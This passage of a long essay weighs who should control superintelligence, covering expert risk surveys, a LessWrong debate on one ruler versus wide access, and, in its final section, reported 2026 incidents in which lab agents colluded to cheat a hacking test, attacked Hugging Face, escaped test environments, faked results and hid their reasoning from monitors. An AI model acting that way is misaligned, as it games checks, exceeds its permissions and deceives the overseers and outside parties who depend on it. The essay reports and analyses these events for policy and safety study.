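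The experts expected power centralisation to be one of the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. It was also one of five risks that they thought had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical precautions. They gave competition between AI developers a 16.6% chance without further precautions, but it was not among those five, so they seem to have thought that practical precautions could bring its chance below 10%.

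The probability given for power centralisation covers more outcomes than permanent dictatorship. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might be better grouped with 100 million deaths than with one million. The percentages are averages of personal judgements, which nobody can yet check against events.

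Across the 24 risks, the experts gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for prevention, and thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable. This is a particular problem for power centralisation, because those best placed to stage a coup are among those responsible for preventing it.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the problem the organisation's highest priority rating. Rose Hadshar wrote the profile and also co-wrote the Forethought report, so this is not independent confirmation. The profile is about a small group making all the important decisions about the future. A coup is one way this could happen, but a company might also become so rich that it could ignore governments, or people might come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured their makers. Only a few dozen people were working on the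 problem.

The profile also gives reasons for doubt. AI progress might slow down, rivals might keep up with the leader, and existing institutions might adapt. A plotter might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on him. Warning people could also backfire by giving ambitious leaders ideas or prompting them to race to seize power first.

### Whether stopping proliferation requires concentrated power

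80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce racing and misuse, but leaves open whether it would reduce the other risks from AI overall. One commenter argued that a good deal of concentration is unavoidable.

The reader argued that if superintelligence let almost anyone design cheap weapons that nobody could stop, somebody would have to prevent superintelligence from spreading. Defences alone wouldn't be enough, because they would have to work against every such weapon. One such weapon might be mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which could threaten everyone on Earth. Deterrence works between a few nuclear powers but would fail with thousands of actors, some of them terrorists. Controlling weapon materials might mean watching every laboratory in the world, and a government able to do that might as well restrict the AI.

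Since nobody can recall a released model and defences take time to install, the reader expected a period in which very few people controlled superintelligence. On this view, the best hope is to widen political control, so that many people decide what those few do with it. This might involve a legislature voting on its priorities, or consultation with digital representatives of the voters.

Another participant agreed that some concentration, perhaps a lot, was probably necessary, and suggested spreading AI while building up defences, which could work only if nobody was far ahead. A different commenter wanted to ban superintelligence until people knew how to use it well, and complained that the profile had not considered this. A ban would need enforcers too, but they would not need superintelligence as long as nobody else had it.

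The strongest part of the reader's argument is that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous project, but that person doesn't need to command an army or run the leading AI company. International nuclear inspectors, for example, have no bombs and report to an agency with many member countries. An AI inspectorate could only find large data centres and check how they were being used, while a court or several governments decided whether to shut one down. This would limit and share the power of enforcement without giving it up. It might still fail against a state that refused to comply, since somebody would then have to use force.

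### Checks on an enforcer with the strongest AI

If the enforcer does have superintelligence far ahead of everyone else's, and its director decides to stay in power, elections and court rulings might do little to stop this. A judge can order the director to resign, but somebody has to carry out the order. The officials who defied Kapp could have done that for their elected government. If AI does all the work, the order can be enforced only when the AI obeys courts.

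Events may also move too fast for institutions to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes what twentieth-century history would look like at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. A court that needs six months to hear a case would be too slow to restrain a director whose AI thinks thousands of times faster than a judge.

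Outside audits would be weakest when they were most needed, because auditors with inferior AI might miss a hidden loyalty. Audits should work better before the enforcer surpasses the auditors' AI. Competing developers can also monitor one another while their systems are about equally capable, but a sudden jump in capability could end that within months.

Requiring several people's permission is more promising. If five officials must approve each use of the AI, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving an abuse, the chance that all five approve is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But if the director's AI advises them all and finds an argument that works on any of them, the chance could be much closer to 30%. The officials also need real control over the machines, such as cryptographic keys that the system can't run without, because the director could ignore a rule on paper.

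Unlike most of these checks, an AI that refuses illegal orders doesn't get weaker as the enforcer's AI gets stronger, because the strongest system in the world would be the one refusing. But its developers would have to train it well in advance, and others would have to stop the director from retraining it or replacing it with a more obedient model. He might also deceive it about the facts.

Physical dependence on other countries could also help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. An enforcer whose data centres were abroad could lose much of its computing power in an afternoon if the host governments turned against it. Withholding new chips would take years to have the same effect, so it would protect better against permanent rule than against a coup. It would also stop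 working once the enforcer's robots could build chip factories. A state could also keep enough human soldiers that no large operation was possible without them, but its army might then be weaker than a fully automated rival.

Most of these checks have to be in place before the enforcer pulls ahead, because afterwards it could persuade, hack or outpace the people trying to add them. If its lead were small, nearly all the checks would keep working, but the enforcer would also find it harder to stop a determined developer.

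## The 2026 debate on an AI that obeys one or a few people

If all these checks failed, everyone's life would depend on what the person in control wanted. In 2026 two writers on LessWrong, Seth Herd and cousin_it, debated whether an obedient superintelligence would be least dangerous in the hands of one ruler, a small group or almost everyone. Herd cautiously favours one ruler or a small group, while cousin_it would prefer many people to have their own powerful AI.

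They each wrote a draft, sent it to the other privately, and revised it to answer the other's points. They repeated this about ten times over a month before publishing, and still disagreed at the end. Herd's side became too long for the format, so he published the full version separately as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026).

### Herd's argument about secure power

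Herd thinks the saying that power corrupts is a mistake about cause and effect. In his view the competition for power corrupts people, and power that nobody could take away would probably improve them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people, including most powerful people, wish others well more than they wish them ill.
2. People's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, and over time so does their character. Fear and competition make people worse, and safety makes them better.
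3. Rulers have done most of their harm because they were competing for wealth or power, afraid of losing it, or badly informed.
4. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
5. So most people in that position would treat others well, and would become better over the decades or centuries of their rule.

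Herd's longest example is the Russian nobility in the last decades of serfdom. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and nobles facing financial ruin seem to have committed some of the worst abuses. He concludes that the nobles were mostly selfish rather than sadistic, and that a selfish person who could be generous without giving anything up usually would be. He admits that he learned everything he knows about the period from two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument but adds little evidence for it.

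Herd predicts a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results if one person controls a superintelligence for as long as they like. For the people most likely to get that control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%. He is thinking of an extremely sadistic or unempathetic ruler, who might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Even a 1% chance of this is high, because nobody could end it. Herd says he is very uncertain and found almost no other close analysis of the question.

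The estimate also depends on Herd's definition of a good future, which is one that the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would on the whole approve of. A permanent dictatorship with contented subjects could therefore count as good, even if they had to hold a festival every year in the ruler's honour. Anyone who thinks that losing all say over the future is itself a catastrophe would have to count many of Herd's good outcomes as bad, except those in which the ruler gave power back.

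### Why cousin_it expects mistreatment

Cousin_it thinks that rulers treat people worse the less power those people have. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted the profits from Congolese rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's rubber.

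But being useless to the powerful may be no safer than being useful. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it still destroyed their societies. Herd points out that the settlers wanted the land, whereas a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies would hardly miss it. Cousin_it replies that such a ruler could spare land for whatever creatures he liked best, and they might not be us. He could make new ones, or keep a few people and discard the rest. Even if he wanted to help everybody, he might impose his religion on them or try to "cure" gay people.

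They disagree most directly about advice. Herd imagines a ruler with an honest AI adviser that is cleverer than any human, but cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept one. He argues that rulers have always liked yes-men, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. Herd replies that a very capable AI wouldn't flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to order it to and would remember giving the order. But Herd accepts in a footnote that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to ask for flattery. This is a large concession, because the fourth premise depends on the ruler wanting to hear the truth.

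An obedient AI would also carry out orders that a person might have refused. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), which is otherwise optimistic about AI that follows instructions, lists this as a danger and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. A ruler who is usually kind could still give a terrible order, and there would be no one like Petrov to stop it.

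### Comfort and complacency

One reader objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong, though many first try to distract themselves with entertainment or shopping. A superintelligence could supply distractions that never wore off. The reader imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who would face difficulties only by asking for them, and doubted that the child would grow up wise.

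Herd relies partly on the idea that a ruler who is free to reconsider for centuries will probably ask the AI at some point to help him become a better person. The reader replied that the ruler might ask for something else first. Suppose he has a 1% chance each year of making the wise request. If nothing else can happen, the chance that he makes it within 500 years is 99.3%. Now suppose he also has a 2% chance each year of asking the AI to alter his mind in a way that removes any wish to improve. The chance that he ever makes the wise request falls to one in three, however long he has.

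Herd responded that he did not expect anyone's values to change. He said the average person's existing values would produce good results if that person had enough power and intelligence to act on them. The ruler would only have to tell the AI to make life better for people. This weaker claim is easier to defend than the claim that secure power improves character, but in making it Herd gives up the most original part of the essay. It also makes the first ruler's existing character matter more.

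Another reader pointed out that rich people who are safe still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might reshape culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but thought a ruler who wanted admiration could most easily earn it by giving people what they wanted. He added that the ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". In his essay, however, he lists mind control for adulation among the risks and calls it intuitively evil, which is surely the better view.

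### Experiments on power

Psychologists have studied people who hold a little power for a short time, though nobody can run an experiment on absolute power. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which most leaders served their group's goals. But when their positions were insecure, leaders with a strong desire to dominate acted selfishly, for example by keeping a skilled member from influencing the group's work. This supports Herd's view that insecurity makes powerful people behave worse.

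The same experiments are also evidence against his view. Maner and Mead found that threats from inside the group made some leaders more selfish, but that this selfishness disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group, presumably because the leaders needed their followers to win. A ruler of the whole world would have no rival group to compete with.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* is stronger evidence against Herd. Leaders in its games were completely free to divide real money between themselves and their followers, and could choose options that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more discretion. The second study followed 240 people over time. Those who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but the paper reports that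 honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

These leaders grew worse as they became freer to do what they liked, even without a threat to their position. Herd could answer that they stood to earn money, whereas his ruler would already have everything. But people compare themselves with others. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review, describes brain-imaging evidence that power increases people's dislike of having less than others and reduces their dislike of having more. A person who cares about being above everyone else won't necessarily share his wealth just because he has plenty.

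Other research suggests that power mainly amplifies a person's existing character. *Out of Control!?* (2015) mentions an experiment in which people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when they were thinking about themselves as individuals than when they were thinking about themselves as members of a group. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) likewise considers "power corrupts" an oversimplification, since power can increase moral behaviour as well as reduce it. If power amplifies character and most people are fairly kind, Herd may be right about most people. But this research is weak evidence about how someone would behave if they ruled for centuries, since the participants took part only briefly and had modest sums at stake.

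### The Great Leap Forward

Herd also argues that dictators have killed far more people through ignorance and bad management than through malice. One of his examples is Mao Zedong's campaign against sparrows, which was part of the Great Leap Forward, the attempt from 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. People killed the sparrows to protect the grain, and the insects that sparrows eat multiplied. This contributed to a famine that also had many other causes. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 45 million people died, including two to three million whom officials and militias tortured to death or summarily killed. Many other estimates of the total are nearer 30 million. Dikötter's figures fit Herd's claim that mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice.

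But Mao's ignorance was partly his own doing. Local officials reported impossible harvests because honest reports could ruin them, and the state then took grain that the villages needed to eat. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures. Mao denounced him, dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar doubts. The government continued its policies, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine.

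Herd could say that Mao punished Peng because he saw him as a rival, and that a ruler without rivals would have had no reason to do so. This is plausible, because Mao did treat Peng's letter as a challenge to his leadership. But Peng had told him the truth, and Mao rejected it. An honest AI adviser would have helped only if Mao had been willing to listen.

Cousin_it also uses famine as an example. Under British rule, India had repeated famines that killed millions, and after independence it had none on that scale. The economist Amartya Sen attributes this to elections and a free press, which put strong political pressure on a government not to let people starve. Sen and Jean Drèze also observed that ordinary hunger and disease kept killing huge numbers of Indians, so sharing power solved only part of the problem.

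The example supports cousin_it's fear of unaccountable rulers better than it supports his remedy, because Indian voters gained a share in decisions about food without each gaining the means to build a dangerous weapon.

### Selection of rulers

Herd's first premise is about most people, but the few who could end up ruling the world may not be typical. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, and agrees that such people are more common among the powerful. If the true share is 1%, and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to win a struggle for control of a superintelligence, the chance that the winner is one of them is about 9%, near the top of Herd's range. If each is a hundred times as likely to win, the chance is about 50%.

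Nobody knows the right multiple. *Cheating at the Top* (2021) links dishonesty more consistently with a dominant personality than with holding power, which suggests that some of the bad behaviour people blame on power comes from the kind of people who seek it. That would support Herd's claim about what power does to people but weaken his estimate of how a ruler would behave. In *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt suspects that a nontrivial fraction of people would do terrible things with absolute power, which is compatible with Herd's 1% to 10%.

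A reader objected that good people might refuse to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd expected them to overcome their scruples once their AI told them that the alternative was extinction or a permanent dystopia. But a bad person's AI could tell him the same thing, and he would need less persuading. A rule that allows takeovers by people who sincerely believe they are saving the world would also allow many tyrants to take over.

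Giving control to a small group that decides by majority reduces the risk from one horrible ruler. If each of five rulers independently has a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that a majority are horrible is only about 0.1%. Herd agrees that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and safer still if it answered to the public. But if any of the five can use the superintelligence alone, the relevant risk is the 23% chance that at least one of them is horrible. The rulers' chances of being horrible probably wouldn't be independent either, since people who seize power together usually have a lot in common.

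### Herd's argument against wide access

Even readers who expect a bad ruler could prefer one to the alternative Herd describes. His second argument concerns AI that can invent new weapons or quickly build still better AI:

1. If most people have such AI and it obeys them, some of them will try to use it for mass destruction or to take over.
2. They will fail only if defence beats attack in every field, or if somebody watches everyone closely enough to stop them first.
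3. Defence is unlikely to win in every field.
4. Whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.
5. So wide access leads either to disaster or back to concentrated power.

The third premise is stronger than it may look. If there are twenty possible kinds of attack, and defenders have a 95% chance of keeping ahead in each, they have only a 36% chance of keeping ahead in all twenty. Herd lists tailored viruses, tiny assassin drones, home-made nuclear bombs and asteroids steered at the Earth among the possible attacks, and expects the AI to think of others. As factories and computers became smaller and more efficient, the surveillance would have to become more detailed, until it resembled Bostrom's panopticon.

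Mutual deterrence might help for a while, but it works best when everyone knows what everyone else can do, and the weapons would keep changing. Herd worries that whoever first found a decisive weapon would have a strong reason to use it before someone else did, so the winner would tend to be the most vicious person with access rather than a typical one.

He applies this only to future systems that could threaten humanity's survival. He thinks that wide access to present open-weight models probably makes the world safer, and that access to the next generation might too, even if those models are dangerous in more ordinary ways. A reader asked why anyone should accept open models with superhuman skill in biology. Herd said that he would rather they lacked such skill, and hoped developers would remove large parts of the training data, but he saw a drawback in closed models too, because nobody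 else could use AI to resist the company or government that controlled them. He admits that the point at which access becomes too dangerous is a judgement call, and the leaders of the AI race will probably make it.

### Whether defences would keep up

Cousin_it argues that a small attacker could not threaten the whole world for long, because defences would improve along with weapons. If an AI in someone's basement designed a virus, an AI in someone else's might design the cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. Nuclear weapons and asteroid strikes need large preparations that a government with better AI would notice. Small AI would therefore be useful mainly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful.

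Cryptography is the best precedent. Each extra binary digit in a secret key roughly doubles the work of an attacker who tries every possible key, while the defender's work barely rises. But *Machines of Faithful Obedience* calls this extremely lucky. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because a contagious virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be delivered to billions of people.

Cousin_it concedes that somebody might invent a machine in their basement that could destroy the world, and hopes that stronger AI elsewhere would think of it first. He considers bad rulers a much more certain danger. Bad rulers may well be more likely than such a machine, but extinction is worse than most tyrannies, so choosing which to risk depends on severity as well as likelihood.

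His defence also relies on a government whose AI is much stronger than everyone else's. Herd notices this and argues that anyone strong enough to stop every dangerous project could probably use that strength to crush any opposition. He takes seriously the comparison with private firearms, which can't defeat an army but can make oppression harder. He doubts that the comparison would hold against a ruler whose soldiers were machines and whose AI also controlled the news.

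A participant in the discussion suggested keeping something like the present system, in which AI companies sell access to their best models but refuse certain requests. Billions of people could use a superintelligence that would not help any of them make a bioweapon. A more democratic process would have to set the restrictions, and neither hackers, the company, the head of state nor anyone else could be allowed to seize the system. To prevent this, the participant half-seriously suggested putting the servers on the Moon. The proposal separates using AI from controlling it, which both essays tend to treat as the same thing, but it requires an AI that refuses some orders even from its owner and is therefore not fully obedient.

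### Naam's plural world

The writer Ramez Naam makes a more confident case for wide access. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on trustworthy people being the first to build a single superintelligence, with a "Plural" world, in which billions of people have access to many different models. He accepts that the plural world would have accidents and malicious users. He argues that the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone had them too but still improved life overall, whereas the concentration of power led to some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is too dangerous to share, and complains that their fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

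Naam is right that open societies have a much better record than dictatorships. His comparison with earlier inventions is weaker, because nobody could use a mobile phone to kill a million people. A reader asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The fear is also no longer based only on thought experiments, because the United Nations panel has evidence of AI agents that did not follow instructions.

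The burden of proof is also less one-sided than Naam suggests, because nobody has lived under a ruler with a superintelligence or in a world where everyone had one. The history he cites supports having many decision-makers and competing institutions, but it is little evidence for or against giving billions of people the ability to invent weapons.

### A number between one and everyone

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people should hold power after superintelligence if the aim is the best possible long-run future. Its main model has some people, whom it calls bodhisattvas, who would use distant space to create flourishing lives. Others, called rivals, want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Most people are easygoing and don't care what happens in distant galaxies. The bodhisattvas can then buy those resources cheaply, and their share of them is

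B / (B + R)

where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If one person in 10,000 is of each kind, the expected share depends on the number of powerholders as the table shows. The last column adds destroyers, any one of whom would ruin everything, at one person in a million.

| People who hold power | Expected share, no destroyers | Expected share, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
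| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 100 million | 50% | practically 0% |

A single ruler does badly because he is very unlikely to be a bodhisattva, even if he is pleasant. Adding people at first raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but later it mostly raises the chance of including a destroyer. Across several such models, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. It also expects a sole ruler to surround himself with people who depend on him and won't argue. It thinks that going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred would bring most of the benefit of having equals who disagree.

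Forethought warns that these figures are very sensitive to guesses about how common each type is. Its best guess for the true optimum is higher than the models suggest, partly because coups are unfair and tend to select bad people. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, but a thousand party loyalists might bring hardly more diversity than their leader alone. The resource market works only if people can keep what they buy, so it assumes the stable peace that Herd thinks wide access would destroy.

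### Neither option

After the debate, Herd wrote that he and cousin_it had been making separate points more than disagreeing. Cousin_it had warned against putting the elite in charge of transformative AI, and Herd had warned against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over. Herd thinks people should heed both warnings. The two still disagree about how dangerous one ruler would be, but both would prefer either to build no superintelligence or to build one that acts on good values of its own.

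A footnote in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* further weakens the case for concentration. Herd says he would be undecided between concentration and proliferation if he weren't also worried about severely misaligned AI, which every extra developer makes more likely. The debate assumes that the AI obeys, which removes that worry and leaves even Herd, who defends the single ruler, without a clear preference.

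Herd still thinks the choice matters, because he expects the first superintelligence to follow instructions and fears that nobody will manage to stop it from being built. He thinks the American president will probably control it, and suggests putting a lot of effort into the 2028 election. An AI with good values would not depend on a good president, but its developers would have to choose those values, and if they chose badly, people might be unable to overrule the AI. Delay would give developers more time to get the values right, if somebody could make them all wait.

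## Frontier AI in the hands of a few companies: the incidents and pauses of 2026

Some developers waited in 2026, although each decided for itself and none waited long. The year also came closer than any before it to testing the control claim, because a handful of companies held the most capable models and chose who could use them. If it is safer for a few companies to hold such models than for many to, these companies should have been able to keep dangerous skills away from attackers and to stop when something went wrong. They did both to some extent, but the year's most notorious incident began inside one of these companies, with a model it never meant to release.

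### Restricted access

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Customers of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, lost access when it was suspended. OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August that Astra might reach "Critical", the threshold in the company's safety rules for the most dangerous hacking ability.

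Restrictions like these probably prevented some misuse, because the developer can refuse any request, though nobody can measure how much. They could not protect anyone from a model that misbehaved before its release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson conceded in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### The attack on Hugging Face

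In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data for other developers.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began in May and June, when it started training several research models for internal use only. Many of the training environments gave the agents no internet access or way to communicate with one another, but they began using a shared message board anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skill. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

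Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, though people had previously believed that only one or two were responsible (Washington Examiner, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named (Fortune, 2026).

No rule about customers could have prevented the attack, because the agents were OpenAI's own. It wasn't misuse, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for it. It was closer to a loss of control, but a limited one, because people were able to stop it.

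The size of the attack also shows that AI agents can act far less independently than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of attacking, about twelve would attack. Hundreds joined because they could read one another's messages and imitate what worked. But about 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so agents that are trained together don't always act together. This is mildly encouraging evidence that some machines would refuse to take part in a coup.

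The attack is strong evidence that a single holder can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that more holders would be safer. If fifty companies had been training similar models with similar precautions, there would have been fifty chances of such an attack, and some companies might have responded more slowly. Adding companies would not solve the problem of containing AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

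### What the companies stopped

A few companies could at least stop quickly.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released as planned, but GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
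| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic also paused some of its work over the summer, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's goals match what people intend. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were to follow.

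These decisions were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic announced its delay six days after its newly listed shares first fell below their offer price. The companies' willingness to give something up for safety is the year's best evidence for the control claim. If thousands of groups had been able to train such models, one company's decision would have made little difference.

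Amodei welcomed the voluntary White House accord, but argued that one company's retreat from its promises would be enough to endanger the public. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of keeping its promises for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 59% with five companies and 0.5% with fifty. This favours having few companies, but 59% is still low, and a law that bound all five would be better than relying on voluntary promises.

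The pauses were also short. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit under which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). A company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up, as in the race model, so it has a reason to do less than it wants the law to require. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

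Outsiders also found it hard to tell whether a pause was still in force. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults they had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that no remaining route was one "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

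### Outside evaluators

After the attack, OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The investigators describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

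Six days was very little time to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files. Even if all three had worked eight hours a day, each would have had to read about eight a minute. They still established that hundreds of agents had taken part, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the attack.

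In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says the evaluators have started work at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise excellent but reports that neither company is fully keeping it, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them, since it could follow the letter of the rule while ignoring its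 purpose.

Even an evaluator who sees everything can't order a company to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that each stage of a model's development requires a safety review. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Evaluators increase the number of people who know what a company is doing, but not the number who decide what it does. Amodei's proposed law, by contrast, would let the government block a model that failed its tests.

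### Late disclosures

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's accessed systems they should not have. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

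*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it was introducing a new way for staff to report safety problems. Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, the agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of Condon's report.

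The harm from these cases seems to have been small, and none of it was close to a catastrophe. The Commission said no private information had been involved, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

The delay in reporting is more worrying. The Australian government didn't learn until September about a June incident involving access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government can't protect people's records from an intrusion it doesn't know about. If something much worse had happened in June, the government might have found out too late to respond.

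Concentrating frontier AI in a few companies contributes to this problem, because the people who know about an incident may all work for the company that caused it. But it also makes the problem easier to solve, since a government needs reports from only those companies. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Tracing incidents would be much harder if thousands of anonymous people were running their own copies of a model.

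The US government may make such reports compulsory. On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has said that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. The force has 120 days to make recommendations. It is considering whether companies should have to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, and will also report on the dangers of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

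Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Some of his opponents think even Amodei's speed limit is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues for the permanent ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders have proposed. In early December, the companies still mainly decided for themselves whether to pause.

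### Thousands of agents to monitor

YonatanK argued that a small population could more easily monitor its own use of AI. The frontier AI companies of 2026 have far fewer people than a society of eight million, but they still struggle to monitor their agents. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many of the incidents may turn out to be trivial, but investigators still have to check them.

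Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each takes one action a minute that might matter, or 43.2 million a day in total. If software flags one in 10,000 as suspicious, people have to examine 4,320 a day. If each reviewer can examine 50 a day, the company needs 87 reviewers, or 173 if it doubles the number of agents. These numbers would be the same if the world's population were eight million instead of eight billion, but the company would have far fewer people to recruit from.

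In growth models, AI researchers add to the research workforce, but each added researcher also needs monitoring. A company could limit the monitoring work by running fewer agents, but it would then get less research done. OpenAI instead expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Monitoring could then keep up with the number of agents, but only if the monitoring models are reliable and the agents can't deceive them.

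In November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) cautions that the sources were anonymous and that the report contained no comparable measurements over time of how well people could control the models. It would be a mistake to dismiss so many insiders, but outsiders can't yet tell how often such deception happens or whether it is getting worse.

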